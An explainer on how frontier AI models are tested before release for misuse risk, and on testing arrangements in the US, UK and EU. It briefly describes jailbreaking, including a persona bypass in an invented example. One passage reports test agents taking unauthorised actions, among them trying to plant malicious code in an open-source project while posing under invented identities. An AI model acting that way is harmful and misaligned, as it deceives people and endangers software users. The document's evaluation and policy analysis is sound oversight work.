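# Confidential misuse testing of frontier AI models before release: who should run it, and how the public can be kept informed

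## What is tested before release, and why is so much of it secret?

Misuse evaluation means testing how much an AI model would help a person cause serious deliberate harm, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological or chemical weapon. It is pre-deployment if it happens before the developer releases the model to the public or to outside customers. The models that matter most here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, made by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models and also give access to outside evaluators, which include public agencies and private organisations.

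A misuse evaluation measures only the model's contribution to a risk. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines misuse risk as the probability of a deliberate harm combined with its size. An attacker usually has to complete a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Whether the harm happens also depends on who wants to cause it, what materials they can get and how well society defends itself.

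### The terms, with a bicycle lock

The real subjects of these tests are unsafe to describe in detail, so this section uses a harmless example. In it, a developer has built a model called Heron, and the worst misuse anyone fears is bicycle theft.

A *scenario* describes an attacker, their goal and their route to harm, and evaluators base their test tasks on it. In a scenario for Heron, a beginner with no training might want to open a common type of bicycle lock outside a railway station. The thief has to recognise the lock, choose a tool, open the lock within five minutes and sell the bicycle. Heron might help a lot with choosing the tool but not at all with the sale. One ability can call for several scenarios, since a professional gang would use the same advice differently from an opportunist.

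*Uplift* is the extra success a person has with the model, compared with the same person using other tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

Suppose that 40 beginners try the lock with only a search engine, and 4 succeed. Another 40 have Heron as well, and 20 succeed, so U is 5. A ratio of 1 would mean that Heron added nothing. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The ratio needs to be read alongside the raw figures, because a rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 also gives a ratio of 5, and a single lucky beginner with Heron can make the ratio infinite if nobody succeeds without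 it.

A *threshold* is the result at which the developer or a public authority treats the model as dangerous enough to need stronger protection or review. Suppose Heron's threshold is a ratio of 3. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it aims to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. If the threshold were chosen after a test had produced a ratio of 5, with a launch date approaching, people would find reasons to set it at 6.

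*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to get such results: automated question sets and tasks, which are quick and repeatable; manual probing by experts, known as red-teaming; and trials with human volunteers, like the one with the 80 beginners. When the real task is too dangerous to attempt, evaluators use a safe proxy, here a practice lock with the same mechanism as the real one. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it resembles the real task, and someone has to demonstrate that it does.

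### Why evaluators test the model with its safeguards off

The version of Heron that the developer plans to sell will refuse a plain request for help with stealing a bicycle. If an evaluator tests only that version and the beginners make no progress, the evaluator cannot tell whether Heron has no useful ability with locks or has plenty but was blocked by the safeguards.

Evaluators run a *capability evaluation*, a test of what the model can do when its safeguards are reduced or removed. They ask for a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing. AI Security Institute staff want both that version and the one meant for release, and want to be able to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. They test without safeguards because safeguards can fail. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues,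 2025) lists the ways an attacker can get past them: using jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat refusals), retraining the model through a service the developer sells, or stealing the model. A capability evaluation estimates what such an attacker would gain.

A *safeguard evaluation* tests how well the protections stop harmful use. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute recommends that the developer first state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. For Heron, one requirement might be that a beginner cannot get help opening locks. The developer then lists the protections, which may block harmful answers or keep suspicious users out, and gathers evidence that they work. It also plans to repeat the assessment, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

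Bowen and colleagues consider the four combinations of the two results. If Heron has no dangerous ability and refuses reliably, the developer can probably release it in any form. If it has no dangerous ability but refuses unreliably, release may still be safe, though the developer should repair the safeguards before building a more capable successor. If it has dangerous ability and refuses reliably, it may be fit for sale as an online service, provided nobody can steal or retrain it. If it has dangerous ability and refuses unreliably, it should not be released. Someone who sees only a refusal rate cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with good safeguards, and the two need very different precautions.

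The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also outlines a way to combine the two results into one estimate of risk. Red-teamers measure how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and analysts enter that figure into a risk model along with the capability results and a description of likely attackers. Heron's refusals would make most opportunist thieves give up if getting past them took 40 hours, but would hardly matter if it took four minutes.

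Neither test can prove a model safe. The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower bound on the worst that exists, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. "Safeguards off" can also mean several things, so readers of any published result need to know which version of the model the evaluator had. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had reported cyber tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused requests.

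### Four kinds of secret

People often speak of the secrecy around these tests as one thing. It has at least four sources, with different owners and different lifetimes.

| Secret | In the Heron test | Whose it is | How long it needs protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | How to open the lock | Nobody's property; experts, evaluators and governments hold it in trust | As long as the harm remains possible, perhaps decades |
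| Test items | The exact questions, tasks and marking schemes | The evaluator | Until the evaluator retires them |
| The model and trade secrets | Heron's design, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its launch date | The developer | The date until launch; the rest for as long as a rival or thief could profit |
| Unpatched weaknesses | A phrase that defeats Heron's refusals, or a flaw in the lock itself | Whoever can make the repair | Until the repair reaches users |

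The clearest reason for secrecy is that the tests contain hazardous knowledge. An information hazard is harm that could follow from true information becoming known, and a good test of dangerous skills contains a lot of such information in its questions, the model's answers and the transcripts. This justifies withholding the method but seldom the result, because someone with bad intentions learns nothing useful from hearing that Heron crossed its threshold. The exception is a result detailed enough to show which step the model helps with most. An evaluator can withhold that detail and still publish the overall finding. NIST advises developers to publish both results and methodology in as much detail as public safety allows.

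Test questions need protection even when they contain nothing dangerous. If they leak into the data used to train later models, a high score may show only that a model has already been trained on the answers. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, acknowledges that this problem, called contamination, affects any fixed bank of questions. Evaluators also have to keep the questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to refuse exactly those questions and make it look safer than it is. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its queries. These are reasons to keep the test method secret but not the scores, which do not reveal the questions.

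Companies also have trade secrets to protect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word may be able to work out its size and architecture, and that one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. These risks are a reason to guard evaluators' access. Trade secrecy can also justify withholding a result until launch, because the result would reveal that the model exists, but that reason no longer applies after launch. The paper also lists reputational damage among the risks a company takes by letting evaluators in, but a result is not a trade secret just because it would embarrass the company.

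The best reason to withhold a result for a while is that it reveals an unpatched weakness. Even announcing that there is an easy way past Heron's refusals would prompt people to look for it. It may also take time to establish how serious a weakness is. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers thought a set of flaws in one product was "useless" to an attacker until researchers combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's AI agent in half of their attempts.

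Some weaknesses can't be patched quickly. In December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because the flaws are in the mathematics, everyone needs to move to different cryptography, and the two companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they are withholding their methods. The public still learned of the finding before the repair was complete, because people had to know about it to act. Secrecy about a result should have an end date, or at least end when a specified event occurs.

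### One evaluation from handover to public statement

The following test is invented, though most of its steps follow practices that the UK institute has described. Call the evaluator the Lock Institute.

Before Heron arrives, the Institute writes the scenario, the questions and the threshold, and drafts the report with blanks for the numbers. At this stage the developer knows only that the subject is locks.

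At the handover, the developer gives the Institute online access to two versions of Heron, the helpful-only version and the one meant for sale. It also explains its safeguards and shares its own test results. A dozen named people at the Institute now know that Heron exists and when it will launch, while their colleagues hear only a code name. The developer can count the Institute's queries but has promised not to record them.

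The automated tests take a few days. Heron scores far above the previous model, which triggers slower testing with locksmiths and with the 80 beginners. The beginners are told that they are testing an assistant on a practice lock, but not whose assistant it is. The ratio is 5, and only the testing team knows that Heron has crossed its threshold of 3.

Meanwhile, a red team attacks the version meant for sale. After six hours, one member finds that posing as a trainee locksmith gets the model to give full instructions in seven out of ten tries. The helpful-only version identifies a flaw in the lock that the locksmiths had never noticed.

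The Institute then shares different findings with different parties. The developer receives the ratio, the threshold finding and the exact wording of the bypass, because it needs them to make repairs. It does not receive the questions. The lock's manufacturer receives the details of the flaw but does not need to know about Heron's launch. A government department receives the findings on both Heron and the lock, without the trade secrets. The developer repairs the safeguards, the red team tries again, and this time a bypass takes 40 hours.

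On launch day the public learns which versions the Institute tested, for how long and with what access. It also learns that Heron crossed the threshold, that the safeguards failed at first, and how long they held after the repair. The questions and the wording of both bypasses stay private. The flaw in the lock also stays private until the manufacturer has a replacement ready, or until it and the Institute agree that a warning would make owners safer.

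Real evaluators often have less to work with, and too little time for a trial with 80 volunteers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave British testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and models without guardrails in 2025. But Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators typically get days when they need weeks, and that the UK institute and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

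### From company red teams to government institutes

Developers began with red teams of their own staff and hired specialists, and published the findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a launch. Vaccaro and colleagues describe those summaries as terse and nearly impossible to reproduce. Britain began building its institute's testing team in November 2023. The US government announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two countries' institutes later jointly tested models from both companies before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing unit, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models still unreleased, according to its parent agency's *CAISI Signs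 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which adds that developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Official testing has since become less visible to the public. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the US administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. A voluntary US testing framework, which the White House finalised in August, was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports from later that month that the UK institute would not get to test new models from the two companies.

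## How does the US government test models before release?

The US government tests unreleased models under two arrangements, and developers can legally refuse both. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has agreements with individual companies that cover national security risks in general. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second process that measures only cyber capability. The order gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks.

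### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with CAISI when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and the two older agreements continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta, which also builds large models, was not among these five developers.

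CAISI tests models before launch, often with reduced safeguards, and can also examine them afterwards and do joint research with the developer. Staff from other parts of government can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes and that regularly gives it feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, as NIST announced in May. That could matter a good deal for weapons-related tests, because judging whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate may require comparing it with secret information.

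CAISI's figure of more than 40 evaluations counts all completed evaluations, whether or not they were published. It covers work under agreements that allow testing both before and after release. NIST gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations concerned misuse or how many led a company to change anything. CAISI's public reports have been halted since June, so more detail is unlikely soon.

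Evidence about results is limited and indirect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the skill of CAISI's staff, whom people in Washington rate highly, because companies write the system cards and could hardly publish findings from classified tests. Still, the cards don't document any case in which CAISI's testing made one of these models safer.

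CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year, according to Transformer, which counts $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. On that basis, Transformer puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

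CAISI's legal position is weaker still, because no statute sets out its duties and nobody at the companies or elsewhere in the federal government has to act on its findings. It cannot require a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a problem. Some members of Congress want to write its role into law, but for now CAISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and the administration's support for keeping it.

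### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In May, NIST described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the order put other departments in charge. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the work to the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the Commerce Secretary and several White House officials. They had 60 days to set up the following process.

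1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret and repeatable way to measure how capable a model is at advanced cyber tasks. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, among others.
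3. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether the model is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property apply to that access.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such tools.

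The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. This period comes before release to trusted partners, which in turn comes before public release. A developer could therefore comply by giving the government one week and the partners another before launching.

The threshold determines which models the government would like to see early, but the order does not state what test result would make a model too dangerous to release, or what should happen after such a result. Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer breaks no rule by skipping the process, or by taking part and releasing the model despite unfavourable results.

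Lawyers and policy analysts had other objections. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that, because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and nobody outside government will be able to comment on them, as people usually can with a federal standard. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American signals intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money, and that testing will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about many companies' models, making those systems an attractive target.

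The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who by its reading both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the group that built it can notice. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

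This criticism seems fair, and agencies could address it without publishing the benchmark, because people with security clearances could check the work without any of it leaking. The order already allows agencies to share assessments with outside developers and researchers "as appropriate".

### What is known of the August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around the deadline. On August 4, White House officials reviewed it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The companies had already seen a draft and sent back corrections. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that they could read the final version at the meeting but could not scan or photograph it, so even the participants now rely largely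 on memory. Because the text is still unpublished, everything that follows comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them, and some of it may be slightly wrong.

The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. It reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The developer of a closed-source model keeps its weights private. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

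This is a serious omission for misuse, because anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer can't take it back. American open models should be included even though many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to send them to the NSA first. Some American firms that publish their weights also dislike the exclusion, because customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved (Fortune, 2026).

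Axios's sources found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a "national security risk". One described the government's position as roughly that companies know when they are making a new frontier model. This is odd, because the order calls for a measured threshold. Perhaps the classified benchmark contains the numbers and the framework describes them only loosely for people without clearances, or perhaps nobody had settled the numbers by August. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to submit its next model.

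During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access, though it is unclear whose employees. Fortune took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the rule would also cover internal deployment, where a company uses an unreleased model for its own projects, often well before anyone outside knows about it. It could also keep the company's safety team away from the model while reviewers were finding things for them to fix. Alternatively, the limit could apply to government staff, which would be ordinary information security. The order's wording fits this reading better, since it attaches its insider-risk protections to the government's access.

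Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release, and said several offices would take part in the review. A near-final model is poorly suited to a capability evaluation if its refusals are switched on, and submitting it so late leaves the developer little time to fix problems. In September, companies still did not know how to start the process or who in government would have access to their models.

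### Who tests for biological and chemical misuse?

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capability. It would not flag a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", a phrase broad enough to include biological and chemical weapons, but the order does not instruct the agencies to measure those risks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the framework as a test of hacking.

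The remaining evaluator is CAISI, which the Commerce Department formed from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the new unit to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Through TRAINS, CAISI can borrow specialists it could not afford to hire. The federal government therefore has an evaluator for biological and chemical misuse that can work in classified settings. But CAISI may do only a limited amount of this testing, because trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, and the same $15 million also has to pay for cyber tests, assessments of foreign models and work on standards.

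If testing shows that a model is dangerously good at hacking, the order names the official who determines that the model is covered and specifies who should see it next. The order has no equivalent process for a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. In that case, CAISI would tell the developer and brief other agencies, and the developer would decide what to do.

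### How voluntary is it? The case of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to government officials while the order's 60 days were still running, before the framework existed. About a month into these previews, in late June, two White House offices, one run by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked the company to limit the first release to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Axios's source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

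OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 companies. It sent the government the names of prospective customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its launch announcement, OpenAI said this process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

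CAISI then carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had the go-ahead, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, less than two weeks after the limited preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its talks with the administration and praised the government's technical ability.

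A White House official disputed the phrase "green light". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), the official said that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

The order's text is narrower, saying only that nothing *in this section* authorises a licensing requirement. It leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used one of those powers to impose export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. So even if OpenAI needed no licence, the government may still have had a way to stop the launch if OpenAI refused. The Center for American Progress argued that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every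 later frontier model, which made the programme voluntary in name only.

The evidence for a threat is circumstantial. Axios's source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI also described its participation as voluntary, and it had a reason to cooperate because it hoped to help shape the permanent process. But a company that has seen a rival withdraw its best products because of a government directive will consider that when it receives the next request, even if no one mentions it. Participation is legally voluntary, but a company may still find it hard to refuse.

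Critics object to the lack of stated criteria at least as much as to the pressure. OpenAI had concluded that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 fell short of the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government may have had good reasons for holding the model back anyway, but it published no threshold of its own to compare with that result. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the arrangement an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Others made much the same point in Roytburg and Nolan's reporting, saying that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another and nobody could prove it.

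The episode also shows how the two arrangements worked together before the framework was ready. CAISI did the technical work, while White House offices made the request and Lutnick sought agreement across the government. Axios reported that CAISI did the testing, and Transformer described CAISI as only peripheral to the decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. The two accounts are compatible, because CAISI could examine the model thoroughly and still have little say in the outcome.

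### What changed after September

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Meta, which had no CAISI agreement in May, but not Microsoft, which had one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

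The accord covers biological and chemical risks, which the June order does not, but it makes the companies responsible for them. It creates no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only a start. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but did not name any members.

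On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A change in who directs its staff is likely to matter more than the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both to help manage the center about six months earlier. In November, when the center still had no permanent director, two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials had recently been asked to report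 informally to a White House office.

Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. They are also among the people the NSA director must consult under the June order, Kratsios in his other post as the president's science and technology adviser. If the October plan goes ahead, both arrangements for testing models will involve their offices.

A White House official said the staff had to be moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and the handling of GPT-5.6 makes that easy to believe. Some people outside government told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. Others feared that officials would alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry. The people who negotiate with a company over its launch would also be in charge of the people who test its model.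 If the two groups disagreed about how dangerous the model was, no statute would protect the testers, and they would have no public report in which to say so.

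## How do Britain and the European Union test models?

The UK's AI Security Institute has no more legal power than CAISI. It cannot demand a model, delay a launch or order a fix, and it has access to unreleased models only because developers agree to give it. The European Union has a law, the AI Act, that lets its executive body, the European Commission, require access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. So far, however, the UK institute's testing has produced many more results than the EU's.

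### Access by agreement in Britain

The AI Security Institute makes a separate arrangement with each developer. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind that December, and in May 2026 it added a partnership with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that the institute was already getting pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and xAI were not on that list.

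In return, developers get outside tests that can back up their safety claims and find weaknesses their own staff missed, as the AI Security Institute argued in 2024. A state body can also draw on sensitive knowledge of real attackers, which a developer can't easily buy. The institute gets some of that knowledge through partnerships with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, and with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

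The NCSC also works with the institute on how to respond to the findings. In September 2025 they published joint work on adapting vulnerability disclosure, in which security researchers report software flaws privately so that the maker can fix them, to weaknesses in AI safeguards. In spring 2026 they shared advice on how defenders can use advanced AI. Transformer also describes close personal links between the institute and government. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. People with those connections can get a worrying result to a minister quickly, though no law obliges the minister to act on it.

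The institute can test open models without permission because anyone can download their weights. It has assessed several, including China's Kimi K3, which it tested jointly with CAISI. In 2026 it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A dangerous ability found in a closed model before launch may therefore appear within a year in an open model, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

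A developer can also end a voluntary arrangement. Reports emerged in late September 2026 that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 28 the institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so its testers had access to at least that model, either before or after launch. If the companies do withhold later models, the institute has no legal power to obtain them. Narayan has declined to rule out a law on pre-deployment testing, but the government has not committed to one.

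### What the institute tests

The institute's misuse testing concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Its 2024 account described a three-tier pilot scheme. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a worrying rise in capability, testers spend another one or two weeks testing the model by hand, devising new attacks and studying individual successes and failures. A large jump in capability calls for full expert red-teaming and perhaps a trial with volunteers, which can take several weeks.

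The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which on that timetable is enough for little more than the automated tier. The institute does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that.

The AI Security Institute's most detailed public results concern hacking. In spring 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models, and GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete every step of one simulation. The institute also found that the usual limits on how much computing power a model may use during a test change the result. An evaluator with a small budget could report that a model falls below a threshold that a well-funded attacker could push it past.

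In biology, the institute has examined whether protections would withstand a determined user. In October 2026 it reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked well for protein models with downloadable weights, but that further training might undo this protection. It also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from published papers. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects much less than it seems to.

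Tests of this kind can themselves cause harm. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, the institute ran 122 cyber tests with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. These settings gave a better measure of the models' abilities, but also made it possible for the models to reach strangers. According to eWeek, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One Mythos agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over its maintainer. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. It published an account of the incident and had tightened the security of its testing by October.

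### What developers change afterwards

Some of the institute's influence depends on how early it starts testing. When it tested OpenAI's prototype safeguards in 2025, it could report weaknesses while engineers were still free to redesign the safeguards. The institute was still finding weaknesses in 2026, and both companies took them seriously enough to publish them in the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

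The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* goes further, saying that companies work with the institute to strengthen their safeguards in response. This is probably true, but the claim comes from one of the partners. Listing a vulnerability in a system card doesn't prove that the fix worked, and a company is more likely to list a weakness it has fixed than one it hasn't.

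In December 2025, the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that safeguards were improving, but its testers could still get past those of every system they tried, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* noted that protection also varied widely between developers and between types of misuse, so a company could reliably block questions about pathogens and still do badly on fraud or hacking. Two months later, the institute described an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. Companies also have their own red teams, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to the institute.

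Money explains part of the British institute's record. The institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, as Transformer reported in July 2026. It therefore has nearly twice as much money per employee, which helps it pay for computing and volunteer trials. It can also buy tests that its own staff have no time to write. A government notice on Contracts Finder (2025) records a £2.3 million contract, running from October 2024 to March 2025, to administer a fund for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. More money alone would not give CAISI the same influence, because CAISI also has less standing within the US government than the institute has within the British government.

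### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security or society. The companies that put these models on the market, which the Act calls "providers", must assess and reduce those risks, including the risk that someone uses a model for a cyberattack. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers.

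The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official legal text, lets the AI Office test a model on two grounds. The office can test whether a provider is obeying the Act, but only if the documents and information it has requested are not enough. It can also test to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office. Before either kind of test, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may appoint outside experts to test models, and it may request access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fine for refusing.

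The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, specifies that the Commission can request access to a model's weights, the machines that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, a protection the UK institute has to negotiate for.

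Suppose that Heron, the model that knows about bicycle locks, is on sale in the EU and the scientific panel warns that it helps thieves. The AI Office could begin with a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains its own tests and safeguards. If doubts remained, the Commission could order the developer to give access to Heron by a fixed date and appoint a locksmith to run the evaluation. It would have to consider whether the locksmith shared owners, managers or staff with any developer, and look back at least 12 months for contracts with one. Such ties would not automatically exclude the locksmith. The developer could object to the choice, and the Commission could dismiss a locksmith who turned out not to be independent or who failed to protect confidential information about Heron.

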